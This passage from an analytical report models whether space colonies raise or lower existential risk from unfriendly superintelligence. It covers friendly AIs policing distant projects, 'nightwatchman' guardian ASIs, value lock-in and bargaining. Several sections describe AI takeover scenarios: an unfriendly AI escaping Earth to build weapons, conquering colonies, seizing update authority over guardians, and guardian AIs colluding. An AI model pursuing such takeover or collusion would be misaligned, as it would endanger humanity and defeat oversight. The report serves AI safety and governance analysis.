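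Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the relevant number is how many people share information, which may be very different from a census count. Several of the studies that found no effect looked at groups in close contact with their neighbours, and some of these studies used much the same data.

That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't explain everything. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, used ordinary population figures for 40 farming and herding societies and found an effect. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. Similar figures for 20 hunter-gatherer groups had shown no effect. One possible reason is that population size matters only above some threshold,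 since the largest hunter-gatherer group had only about 12,000 people.

Experiments don't settle the matter either. Henrich and colleagues pointed to several in which larger groups got better at tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which paper planes improved over the generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four. The extra designs may have overloaded their memories.

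The evidence about hunter-gatherers partly supports the remark about extreme environments. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 paper, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of their tools better than population density does. Mars would be riskier than anywhere people live now, so colonists might be unusually inventive, though they would probably do more to improve life-support equipment, such as air pumps, than AI.

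These studies make it plausible that a world cut off from everyone else would progress more slowly, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain. They provide little evidence about how fast a modern laboratory would work on another planet, because colonists with a digital library won't forget how to make a computer when one old craftsman dies.

### Worlds linked by radio

A Mars colony that stays in touch with Earth would be much more like Yap than like Tasmania. Even between stars, slow communication would do little to stop people from pooling their work.

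Take the ten worlds with 1,000 researchers each, and suppose that every world receives the others' results d years late. After t years, a world has 1,000t researcher-years of its own work and 9,000(t − d) from the others. The total reaches 1,000,000 when

t = 100 + 0.9d.

The delay between Earth and Mars makes no practical difference. If the worlds were as far apart as Earth and Proxima Centauri, the work would take just under 104 years instead of 100. At 100 light years, it would take 190 years. Sharing stops helping only at 1,000 light years, because each world finishes its own work just as the first results arrive.

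Kremer similarly argued that countries with more people need not advance faster than others, as long as technology can spread between countries, "even with an arbitrarily long lag". Belgium is rich because its people can use technology from everywhere, and few of them had to invent any of it.

Colonies in radio contact don't each have to start from nothing, which supports the researcher-time view. But it also weakens the claim that a tiny colony adds only a tiny danger, because a colony with an eight-thousandth of humanity's researchers could have nearly all of humanity's knowledge. Such a colony could easily build the second superintelligence, though it probably wouldn't build the first.

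The colony matters most if people on Earth decide to stop their research. It hardly affects when the work is finished while Earth continues, but it could determine whether a pause on Earth lasts. Suppose Earth stops after 990,000 of the 1,000,000 researcher-years needed. A team of 100 on Mars would have needed 10,000 years to do all the work alone, but with all of Earth's results it could finish in another century.

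People might not share everything. AI companies publish only part of what they know, and a colony in contact with Earth may have no contact with its best laboratories. Some skills are also hard to learn from documents. Secrecy would bring the worlds closer to the isolated case, with later arrivals and more separate designs.

### Years, researchers or computing power

All these sums count effort in researcher-years, but there are other measures, and the choice greatly affects how much a colony seems to add. Davidson (2021) faced the same choice in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* when estimating the chance that people will develop artificial general intelligence by a given date. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, defines this as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

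Davidson wanted to see how much one could learn just from how long people had been trying and failing since the field began in 1956. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method, which treats AI development as a series of trials. Each trial has an unknown chance of success, and every failure is a reason to think that chance is lower. In a simple version, if the first trial had one chance in 300, the next one after 70 failures has one chance in 370. This is more realistic than a fixed and known h, because estimates should fall as years pass without success.

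A trial can be a calendar year, a certain number of researcher-years, or a certain amount of computing. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with other plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. These figures say nothing about colonies, but the three kinds of trial do suggest different answers about them. Suppose Mars had 1% as many AI researchers as Earth and 0.1% as much computing power:

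| What counts as a trial | How much Mars adds to Earth's trials |
|---|---|
| A calendar year, counted once for all humanity | Nothing |
| A calendar year, counted separately on each world | 100% |
| A researcher-year | 1% |
| A unit of computing | 0.1% |

The second row is in effect the counting argument. It would be right if AI progress depended mostly on something that extra people can't speed up, such as a series of slow experiments, and each world had to wait for it separately. If worlds share their results, the first row applies instead. The last two rows are more plausible given how people have developed AI so far, and which is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers or computers are scarcer.

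### When AI does the research

Researcher-years are a sensible unit only while people do the research. AI systems already do some of the work at the companies that build them. If an AI could do a researcher's whole job, the number of researchers would be roughly C/c, where C is the available computing power and c is the amount one AI researcher needs, including for experiments. The total hazard would then be hC/c. As before, dividing the chips among ten planets wouldn't change this total as long as the planets shared their results.

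But population would no longer limit how much research a colony can do. Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people would use more than ten megawatts of electricity. If one AI researcher needed a kilowatt (an invented figure), one extra megawatt would run 1,000 of them, equal to the settlement's population. Earth would still be far ahead, since a single one-gigawatt data centre would run a million. But research capacity would depend on chips and power stations, so a small colony with plenty of both could do more AI research than a large one without them.

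As long as AI can do only part of a researcher's job, a colony would need skilled people to do the rest. A settlement with plenty of chips but only a handful of AI researchers would then be much less capable than C/c suggests.

Developers can also get more out of their chips by finding better methods. Colonists on Mars could receive these methods by radio and would then need fewer chips. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, a colony with a thousandth of Earth's chips could do ten years from now what Earth can do today. But colonists who wanted to get ahead of Earth would need to run their own experiments, and having only a thousandth of Earth's chips would severely handicap them.

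Data might also be a limit. A September 2026 article by Davidson, listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, is titled *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Worlds can share existing data by radio as easily as they can share methods, so a shortage would mostly hold back worlds that were out of contact.

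If energy became the main limit on AI research, Mars would not be an especially good place to do it. Mars gets only about 43% as much sunlight per square metre as Earth's orbit, so a project that needed a lot of power would do better closer to the Sun. The biggest computing centres in space might then be far from any colonists.

Chips also don't have to be where their users are. A team on Mars could rent computers on Earth, because a delay of up to 22 minutes hardly matters to an experiment that runs for a week. People on Earth could then switch the project off, so it would not be fully independent. It would be more worrying if a company on Earth put its computers on Mars, months away from any inspector, and ran them by radio. A colony with no AI researchers would then be another place where someone could build a superintelligence.

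## Whether a friendly AI on one colony would stop unfriendly ones elsewhere

The counting argument assumes that every attempt to build a superintelligence goes ahead, whatever has happened on other worlds. If the first superintelligence were friendly and could stop later unfriendly ones, extra worlds would be much less dangerous. In the earlier example of ten worlds with a 10% risk each, the chance of disaster would fall from 65% to 10%, because the only remaining danger would be that the first AI was unfriendly.

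Imperfect protection helps less as the worlds multiply. If p is the risk from each of n attempts, and a friendly first AI stops a share s of the later ones, the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − p(1 − s))ⁿ⁻¹.

With ten worlds, a friendly AI that stopped 90% of later projects would reduce the chance of disaster to 18%, and one that stopped half of them would reduce it to 43%. With a thousand worlds, even an AI that stopped 99% of later projects would leave a 67% chance of disaster.

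### The advantage of being first

To stop unfriendly AIs on other colonies, a friendly AI would need the power of what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton. This is a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A friendly superintelligence could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

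The first superintelligence would become a singleton, the argument goes, because a group with a decisive lead in AI could use its better technology to keep everyone else from catching up. How decisive a lead is depends on how fast AI improves. If an AI's abilities double every month, a rival one year behind is about 4,000 times weaker, but if they double every year, the rival is still half as strong and may well be able to resist.

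Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because people have gone from living in small bands to living in nation states and international alliances. But he noted that even a world government would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A Mars colony could therefore end Earth's singleton just by becoming independent.

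Bostrom suggested that a singleton could arise without conquest if all advanced cultures came to share the same values, or if they adopted a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that outsiders gain by joining. Such a code could spread between stars by radio. But it would not restrain an unfriendly AI that had nothing to gain from other worlds' favour, so someone would still need the ability to stop that AI by force.

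### What it takes to stop a distant project

To stop a project on another world, a friendly AI has to notice it, arrive in time, be able to win, and have the authority to act. If it had a 90% chance of managing each of these, it would succeed about 66% of the time.

Satellites could probably find a large computing centre on Mars, since a gigawatt of electricity ends up as a gigawatt of waste heat, but it is harder to tell what the computers are doing. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal for policing other star systems, observes that two very different programs probably look about the same from space. A project could also grow inside ordinary industry. A contributor to *3 stages of competition for the long term future* imagined a country expanding its space industry slowly and stealthily until it reached a critical mass. To be sure what a colony was doing, a friendly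 AI would need inspectors or its own software there.

Whether a friendly AI can arrive in time to stop an unfriendly one depends on how fast the unfriendly one grows. Suppose a laboratory on Mars switches on an unfriendly AI when Mars is farthest from Earth. The news takes 22 minutes to reach Earth. If the friendly AI there is a one-terabyte program with a 10-gigabit-per-second link, a full copy of it can reach Mars about an hour after the unfriendly AI was switched on. If no computer on Mars will run the copy, the friendly AI has to send a ship, which takes about eight months with present technology, or up to three years if a launch window has just closed.

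Now suppose that the laboratory is 10 light years away, slightly closer than the star Epsilon Eridani. News of the project reaches Earth after 10 years. A copy sent as a signal arrives in year 20, and probes travelling at half the speed of light arrive in year 30. If the new AI doubles its energy supply every T years, then by the time a response arrives after R years, the supply will have grown by a factor of

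2^(R/T).

| Response | Time since the project began | Growth if supply doubles every month | Every year | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to Mars | About 1 hour | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Ship to Mars | 8 months | 256 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Signal to 10 light years | 20 years | Up to the star's whole output | 1 million times | 16 times |
| Probe to 10 light years | 30 years | Up to the star's whole output | 1 billion times | 64 times |

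A project that starts with one gigawatt would be using all the light of a star like the Sun after doubling its supply about 58 times. At one doubling a month, that takes about five years. At one doubling a year, the new AI would have more than 50,000 times as much power as humanity uses today by the time the probes from Earth arrived. It would also have had almost the 31 years in which Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines could take Mercury apart.

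The friendly AI would be growing too, but mostly at its own colony, far from the unfriendly AI. It could radio better designs, though not factories, to its probes on the way, and any designs it sent by year 20 would reach them by the time they arrived.

Given these figures, it is fairly reasonable to hope that a friendly AI on Earth could stop an unfriendly one on Mars, but there is little hope of stopping one near a distant star unless the friendly AI arrives before the unfriendly one is built. That requires a lead longer than the travel time. If a colony is 10 light years away and probes travel at half the speed of light, Earth would have to build its friendly AI and launch the probes at least 20 years before the colonists could build their own AI. For Mars, a lead of about a year might be enough, and the friendly AI could then keep machines in orbit there permanently.

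Colonists may also have blocked the fastest route by refusing all software from Earth to keep out an unfriendly AI, which would keep out the friendly one too. They would struggle to tell the two apart, since an unfriendly AI would also claim to be coming to their rescue.

### Brains against resources

It isn't clear how much intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. The contributor who imagined the stealthy expansion thought that a superintelligence on Earth could defeat someone with only a human-level AI and a swarm of collectors around the Sun. But in the cases above, the opponent is also a superintelligence, so the side with more energy and factories should have the advantage. *How to make the future better* raises a related worry that whoever is briefly ahead in technology could make that lead permanent by seizing resources in the solar system that nobody owns yet.

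A friendly AI's ability to protect other colonies depends partly on the resources it starts with. If Earth builds the first one, it would have nearly all of humanity's industry to draw on. If a million colonists on Mars build it, they would start with perhaps an eight-thousandth of Earth's resources. They would need about 13 doublings to catch up, which would take 13 months if their resources doubled every month and 13 years if they doubled every year. The colonists could send copies of the AI to run on Earth's many computers, but governments there might reasonably treat the arrival of a foreign superintelligence as an attack.

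### Who gives the order

Many people hope that a friendly AI will take orders from human institutions. Such an AI might be able to stop a distant project but not have permission to. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which companies, police forces and armies each run a defensive AI that does what its operators intend. None of the operators is responsible for space, or perhaps they don't want to settle it. A hostile AI escapes from Earth and uses the material it finds to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or redirects a large asteroid. The attack kills everyone on Earth, even though the defensive AIs obeyed their instructions perfectly.

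The post proposes a rule for avoiding this. Defensive AIs should control enough resources to beat any weapon that somebody could make from the resources they don't control. The rule is demanding even if defence is much cheaper than attack. If it is k times cheaper, the defenders need a share of at least

1/(k + 1)

of everything available. With k at 100, that is about 1% of the solar system's resources. In terms of sunlight, 1% of the Sun's output is some 20 million times what falls on the Earth, so an AI confined to Earth would fall far short. The post applies the same rule to science, because a hostile AI might invent a weapon that the defenders have never thought of.

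A commenter replied that a giant laser would be thin, fragile and expensive, and that an AI on Earth could wreck it with a cheap projectile. The author tended to agree, but pointed out that the hostile AI could build it farther away. Both are probably right. A large construction site near the Earth would be an easy target for a few years, and the defenders could shoot at it early if they were authorised to. It would be better to settle who can authorise an attack in advance, because a debate lasting several months could use up most of the available time.

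*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the United States, China and other powers could agree by treaty to build one artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a short list of duties, such as preventing invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. It would also stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, or inspect the rival to make sure it was harmless. The proposal is for a world in which AI goes from modest assistance to superintelligence within a year or two and researchers have more or less learned to make it trustworthy.

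The treaty would also stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early. The post compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives up Canada in return for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody would honour that treaty today, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were trading. Colonists could make the same complaint about a treaty that the great powers signed before any colony existed. To allow for changing circumstances, the post lets a consensus of the major powers amend the AI's duties and does not name those powers, but a small settlement on Mars would hardly count as one.

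One commenter doubted that governments need a superintelligence to bind themselves. Governments can already make very strong commitments, for instance by threatening nuclear retaliation, and the commenter thought they mostly don't because they don't know what they want to commit to. This is a fair objection to the idea that better technology will produce a treaty. But an AI that carried out its instructions without exploiting its power would still be useful, because governments would have less reason to fear the enforcer.

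### When attack is easier, and when defence is

Stone expects attack to beat defence in the end, and thinks that creating a superintelligence may always be an existential risk, even if a friendly one already exists elsewhere. A country takes thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy it within an hour. The friendly AI has to keep people alive, while its enemy only has to kill them. An AI that wanted to end all suffering might even set off vacuum collapse, if that is possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

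The nuclear example is less persuasive than it looks, because it shows what one well-armed state can do to another, whereas a new AI would begin with one laboratory. Someone building a first bomb in a country full of inspectors is in a weak position, however destructive the finished bomb would be. Stone's argument also assumes that new civilisations can develop without the friendly AI's involvement, but Stone's own remedy would prevent this by having friendly superintelligences watch all activity across the galaxy. Each could act alone, because messages between them take so long. So the argument mostly shows that a friendly AI has a strong reason to stop a dangerous project early, since it would have little hope of surviving if it acted late.

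If space is defence-dominant, a friendly AI could not stop an unfriendly one that had taken over another colony. Earth would be safe from the unfriendly AI, but no one could rescue the colonists. Aviel Parrack, commenting under Stone's post, imagined a similar case in which a civilisation learns that people are suffering terribly on another world and sends ships to fight a just war, only to find that "there's nothing we can do".

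If defence has the advantage, an unfriendly AI that can't be dislodged from one star also can't take the next one. This lowers the risk of extinction, but it also means that a friendly AI couldn't make every colony safe to live in. A friendly AI that reached an empty star system first could hold it against much larger forces, so people who expect defence to win have a particular reason to send one with the first settlers.

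### A guard on every ship

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Stone's gloomy title in June 2025 and said people would probably find a way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop forbidden acts. In the same discussion, Ord favoured a common constitution for all settlements that would ban attacks, preparations for attacks and improper seizures of territory.

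The idea then appeared in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought, a supplement on space governance suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might have to carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to keep the colony from launching probes to seize others' resources. The supplement is mainly about property, but an AI powerful enough to stop such launches could also stop a colony from building an unfriendly AI.

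Forethought, a research organisation, worked out the idea in August 2026. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people from violence, theft and broken contracts. Forethought argues that enforcement has to be local because news travels too slowly for punishment to work. If an aggressor took over a galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not know for millions of years, and might then prefer strengthening their own defences to punishing it.

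Forethought quotes Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. By that standard, people on Earth could easily govern Mars, but the message delay to a colony 10 light years away would be 40 times too long. The comparison is loose, because those ships also carried soldiers, and soldiers would take longer than three months to reach Mars.

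Under the proposal, a nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone else in its colony by monitoring industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligences. It allows a new superintelligence only if it is loyal to the nightwatchman or too weak to interfere. The nightwatchman also prevents a few galaxy-wide harms, namely races for territory that waste resources, experiments that could destroy everyone, and suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists otherwise govern themselves, though people can ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts between stars, and it might collect taxes for shared projects.

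Every probe that leaves a colony must carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so each new settlement starts with a guard. Forethought admits that this rule is a little stricter than necessary, because a slow ship that can't reproduce its machinery threatens nobody. But no one knows exactly which ships are harmless, and a rogue colony might be able to outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later.

Stone was more hopeful about catching up with early settlers. An interstellar ship launched in the next few decades would be slow, and its passengers probably wouldn't rush on to the next star, so a faster ship could overtake them and invite them to join a common system of government. Stone admitted that this had "bad vibes" and that the settlers might be able to refuse. If they had already built a superintelligence, the only option would be to invite them.

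The rule covers ships that leave the solar system, so it doesn't apply to Mars. A Mars colony would need something more like the treaty AI described above, with a presence on both planets. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested that people should expand inside the solar system before going farther, in steps that each increase everyone's resources tenfold, and see what went wrong after each one. That seems sensible, because a faulty nightwatchman on Mars would at least be close enough for people on Earth to discover the fault and warn everyone else.

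### One bug in every colony

A nightwatchman stronger than everyone around it is itself a danger. If all nightwatchmen are identical, a single bug could endanger every colony at once, and no outside force could correct it. Forethought suggests giving them very different designs, but recognises that more designs mean a greater chance that one is flawed.

Suppose each design for a guardian AI independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the guardians are flawed. With ten designs, there is practically no chance that all are flawed, but a 9.6% chance that at least one is. Ten designs are therefore nearly ten times as dangerous as one if a single rogue colony can destroy everybody, but far safer if the damage stays where it starts. The better choice depends on whether space favours attack or defence, which nobody knows yet.

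Putting several AI designs in each colony may be better. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes dividing the AI into branches that check one another, as the branches of the American government do. If each design had a 1% chance of being flawed, and three independent designs had to act by majority, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03%. But researchers who use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, and three superintelligences might find ways to collude.

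Forethought wants reliability high enough that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and all time, is well below one. With 100 billion star systems, keeping the chance of any failure to 1% would require each guard to have less than about one chance in ten trillion of ever failing. Forethought says nobody can achieve this today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software will eventually make it possible. Even a program proven to follow its specification could still fail in a situation that the people who wrote the specification didn't think of.

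### Watching the colonists

How much surveillance is needed depends on what the guard has to detect. To prevent illegal launches and giant weapons, it might only have to monitor every large industrial site. Forethought hopes that this would be enough and that individuals could keep their privacy.

AI is a harder case. If a superintelligence needs a gigawatt of power, the nightwatchman will find it by monitoring power stations. If better methods let one run on a cupboard full of chips, the nightwatchman has to monitor nearly every computer in the colony. That would be far more intrusive, and a tyrant would be eager to control such a system. Forethought thinks no present government should have that power. It would probably oppose its own proposal if designers couldn't guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

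The nightwatchmen might not have to stay forever. The universe's expansion will eventually carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can pass between them, and the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off without risking a disaster that spreads everywhere. People in each region would still be at risk from an unfriendly AI that arose there, and nobody could prevent cruelty within the region.

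### Could copies keep the same values?

A friendly AI that guards against unfriendly ones as it spreads for millions of years has to keep the same values throughout. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future, and that institutions built on it would probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

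Preserving the text of the rules is the easy part, because computers can compare copies and repair errors. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the guard keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of losing that bit falls to about three in a trillion. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred thousand trillion. No human institution has had anything comparable, because churches and states pass on their principles through people who die and whose successors disagree with them.

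Error correction protects a file, but the guard's behaviour also depends on how it applies old words to new situations, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar machine counts as a weapon. The guard may also have to become more intelligent. The treaty version of the nightwatchman is supposed to keep improving itself so that it can safely allow other AIs to improve too. If each upgrade had a one-in-a-million chance of changing its goals, a guard that upgraded itself once a year would have a 63% chance of changing them within a million years. A guard that never upgraded would avoid that risk but might fall behind the colonists' own AIs.

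Preserving the rules perfectly would be a drawback if they were wrong. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government could fix its laws forever, and says that people should settle the nightwatchman's rules only after careful reflection. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while rules that are too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue groups find loopholes or rewrite them. Forethought considers the nightwatchman close to the least lock-in that would still prevent catastrophe, since the alternatives it mentions would give up either diversity or freedom altogether.

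Updates would help with mistakes, but they can't travel faster than light. If people voted to ban a newly discovered technology, a colony 10 light years away would keep permitting it for another decade, and one across the galaxy for 100,000 years. Forethought expects few emergencies of this kind, because scientists will probably have discovered the main dangers before anyone leaves the solar system. Updates also create a danger. Cryptographic signatures could stop an outsider from forging an order, but an unfriendly AI that took over the legitimate authority on Earth could issue genuine orders to every guard in the galaxy, which would give it control of the colonies.

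Settlers might lock in their values even without a nightwatchman. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant asked what would stop religious settlers from telling an obedient AI to keep them faithful forever, and expected the practice to spread through imitation and competition over who was most devout. Another thought that only a small share of settlers would do this and that dogmas rarely last more than a few thousand years. The second view relies on history from before AI, and Finnveden and colleagues give good reason to think AI could break the pattern. If it did, a colony founded by people hostile to Earth might stay hostile long after the founders' reasons had disappeared.

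### If the unfriendly AI comes first

An unfriendly AI could conquer other worlds with the same advantages that would let a friendly one protect them. It would gain just as much from a lead, its copies would keep their goals just as well, and it could put its own guard in every colony. Bostrom counted this as the main risk of a singleton. Other states can overtake or invade a state that goes bad, take in its refugees or provide a better example, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to do any of this.

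An unfriendly AI would have some advantages over a friendly one. It needs no mandate, so it can act while the friendly AI waits for instructions. Forethought would delay interstellar settlement until people have chosen the rules carefully, but an unfriendly AI has no reason to wait. A delay of 50 years would give a rival travelling at half the speed of light time to occupy everything within 25 light years.

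If the first superintelligence always wins, a colony affects the danger mainly by changing who builds it or how much the builders hurry. Suppose Earth's AI has a 10% chance of being unfriendly and a Martian one would have a 30% chance. If Mars has a 5% chance of finishing first, the overall risk rises only from 10% to 11%. The effect could be much larger if fear of a Martian rival made people on Earth skip safety tests.

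### Bargaining instead of fighting

Suppose a friendly AI holds Earth and an unfriendly one holds a colony 10 light years away. Neither can easily destroy the other. If they fought, the friendly AI would win 70% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources they both want. The friendly AI can therefore expect 56% of the total from fighting (70% of the remaining four-fifths), and the unfriendly one 24%. Any peaceful division that gives the friendly AI between 56% and 76% is better for both than war.

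The bargain would be hard to enforce. Either side could cheat for 10 years before the other could detect it, and probes sent in response at half the speed of light would take another 20 years to arrive. Forethought gives the example of two people in different galaxies who agree to run certain programs for each other. Two million years later, one learns that the other never did. A side that expects to grow faster also has a reason to make peace now and attack later. The two AIs might exchange inspectors, much as *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an arrangement in which an American and a Chinese guard each oversee the other's country. An inspector would have to be strong enough to detect cheating but too weak to take over its host, which might be hard for two superintelligences to arrange.

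A friendly AI would also be easier to blackmail, because it cares about people. An unfriendly AI that had captured a million colonists could threaten to kill them unless it got a larger share. A policy of never giving in would make such threats pointless if the unfriendly AI believed it, but the friendly AI might have to let the colonists die to prove that it was serious.

The prospect of bargaining might still save some lives. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a misaligned superintelligence could have selfish reasons to spare humanity if it thought it might one day meet other intelligent beings, such as aliens or their AIs. An unfriendly AI on Earth would be much more likely to meet a friendly AI from a human colony than to meet aliens, and the friendly AI would care a great deal about how it had treated the survivors. A colony could thus give people on Earth some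 protection without sending help. But the unfriendly AI could satisfy this motive by keeping a few thousand people alive on a small reserve, and humanity would still have lost most of its future on Earth.

Some commenters on Stone's post hoped for cooperation without any messages. In what they call acausal trade, each side predicts what the other would agree to and keeps its part of the bargain, expecting the other to do the same. If this worked, it would avoid the problem of distance. Stone doubted that humanity could rely on it for safety, and did not think people who expanded into space before they had superintelligence could take part at all. Each side would need an accurate model of a mind it had never met, and an unfriendly AI would benefit from seeming more cooperative than it was.

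## The positions compared in one numerical model

Each position has come with its own formula, which makes the disagreements look larger than they are. Most of the positions fit into one small model, built for this report with invented numbers. The model illustrates which assumptions make colonies helpful and which make them harmful, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose that each of n worlds builds an unfriendly AI with probability p, independently of the others. With probability t, an unfriendly AI can destroy every world. Otherwise it can destroy only the world where it arises. The danger, meaning the chance that everyone is lost, is

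t[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + (1 − t)pⁿ.

The first half is the counting formula, in which one unfriendly AI anywhere is enough for catastrophe, and the second half is the redundancy formula, in which every world has to fail separately.

Nobody knows whether an unfriendly AI could reach other worlds, but the formula is a weighted average, so t can also stand for a degree of belief. Someone who is 70% confident that such an AI would reach everybody, and otherwise expects it to reach no other world, can set t to 0.7.

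### When a colony breaks even

If p = 0.1, Earth alone faces a danger of 10%. A second world with the same risk lowers the danger to 1% if t is 0, leaves it at 10% if t is 0.5, and raises it to 19% if t is 1.

With two worlds, the break-even point is 0.5 whatever the value of p. Subtracting Earth's original danger from the danger with two worlds gives

t(2p − p²) + (1 − t)p² − p = p(1 − p)(2t − 1),

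which is negative whenever t is below 0.5. The reason is fairly simple. A second world changes the outcome only if exactly one of the two builds an unfriendly AI. If Earth builds it, the colonists survive with probability 1 − t, and humanity has gained from having a colony. If the colonists build it, they destroy an Earth that would otherwise have been fine with probability t. The two cases are equally likely, so the colony is worth having if an unfriendly AI would stay at home more often than not.

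With n worlds, colonies lower the danger only if t is below

(p − pⁿ) / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ).

| Worlds | Break-even t if p is 1% | If p is 10% | If p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

At a 10% risk per world, ten worlds are safer than one only if t, the chance that an unfriendly AI could reach every world, is below about 0.15. If t is 0.25, two worlds are safer than one, but ten are more dangerous than one.

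As the last column shows, people who think that almost any superintelligence would be unfriendly have more reason to want many worlds, even if distance gives little protection. If p is 90%, Earth alone has a 10% chance of survival. With ten worlds, the chance that at least one survives is 13% even if t is 0.8, because at least one will probably avoid building an unfriendly AI and may be out of reach of those built elsewhere.

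The model assumes that either all unfriendly AIs can cross space or none can. If each AI instead had an independent chance t of being able to cross, the break-even point would stay at 0.5 for two worlds but fall from about 0.15 to 0.10 for ten, because ten worlds would have several chances to produce an AI that could cross.

### Hermits and the value of t

Ord thinks the risk from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated across planets, which puts t close to 1. At t = 0.95, a second world as risky as Earth raises the danger from 10% to 18%, and ten worlds raise it to 62%.

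Rendall expects some colonies to hide successfully, which lowers t. The effect depends on each hermit colony's chance of success, for which the 10% and 20% used here are invented. If ten hermit colonies each have an independent 10% chance, they all fail 35% of the time. With t at 35%, and a 10% risk each that Earth and the colonies build an unfriendly AI, the danger is 24%, so the colonies do harm. If each hermit has a 20% chance, t drops to 11% and the danger to 7%, so the colonies help.

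If hermits succeed or fail independently, t also falls as their number grows. If each has a 10% chance of success, the danger rises from 10% for Earth alone to about 28% with six or seven worlds, and doesn't fall below 10% until there are 22 worlds. So the first few colonies raise the danger and a large number lower it, the reverse of Ord's planetary model. But if one method would let an AI find every hermit, t stays high however many there are, and the danger keeps rising.

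### Holding total research fixed

All these results give every new world its own full-sized risk. On the researcher-time view, ten worlds that share a fixed amount of research have a chance of only about 0.0105 each, and the chance that anybody builds an unfriendly AI stays at 10%. The danger is then

0.1t + (1 − t) × 0.0105¹⁰.

The second term is practically zero, so the danger is about a tenth of t. It is 5% if t is 0.5, 9.5% if t is 0.95, and 10% if t is 1. Colonies never raise the danger in this version, and they lower it whenever t is below 1. The same is true for any number of worlds, because the chance that all of them build an unfriendly AI must be smaller than the chance that at least one does, which hasn't changed.

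A person can therefore agree with Ord about t and still conclude that colonies help a little. The choice between full-sized and shared risks matters far more. At t = 0.95, ten worlds face a danger of 62% if the risks are full-sized and 9.5% if they are shared.

The truth may well be somewhere in between. With strong crowding (a = 0.5 in the research equation), ten separate places create 3.16 times as much total hazard as one. The chance that somebody builds an unfriendly AI is then about 28%, and colonies help if t is below 0.35.

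### Adding a first AI that settles the matter

Now suppose that an unfriendly AI can always reach every world, so that t is 1. Each world's first superintelligence is friendly with probability q. With probability s, the first superintelligence anywhere decides the outcome for everybody, either by stopping all later unfriendly AIs or, if it is itself unfriendly, by destroying every world. Otherwise every world goes ahead with its own, and all of them have to be friendly. The danger is

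s(1 − q) + (1 − s)(1 − qⁿ).

More worlds would probably also mean more rushing, because people on each world would fear finishing second. Rushing would lower q, so the last column of the table shows ten worlds where people take less care.

| s | Two worlds, q = 0.9 | Ten worlds, q = 0.9 | Ten hurried worlds, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10.9% | 15.5% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 38% | 55% |
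| 0 | 19% | 65% | 89% |

If s is 1, the number of worlds has no direct effect, and a colony matters only through its effect on q. If fear of a rival project on Mars lowered q from 0.9 to 0.8, the danger would double. If the colonists did more careful research, or showed people on Earth how to, they could raise q and so reduce the danger. When s is 0.5, two worlds are as safe as Earth alone if each cuts its risk of building an unfriendly AI from 10% to 6.8%.

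Forethought's nightwatchmen are in effect an attempt to bring s close to 1. That would remove most of the danger from having many worlds, but not the danger that the first AI is unfriendly.

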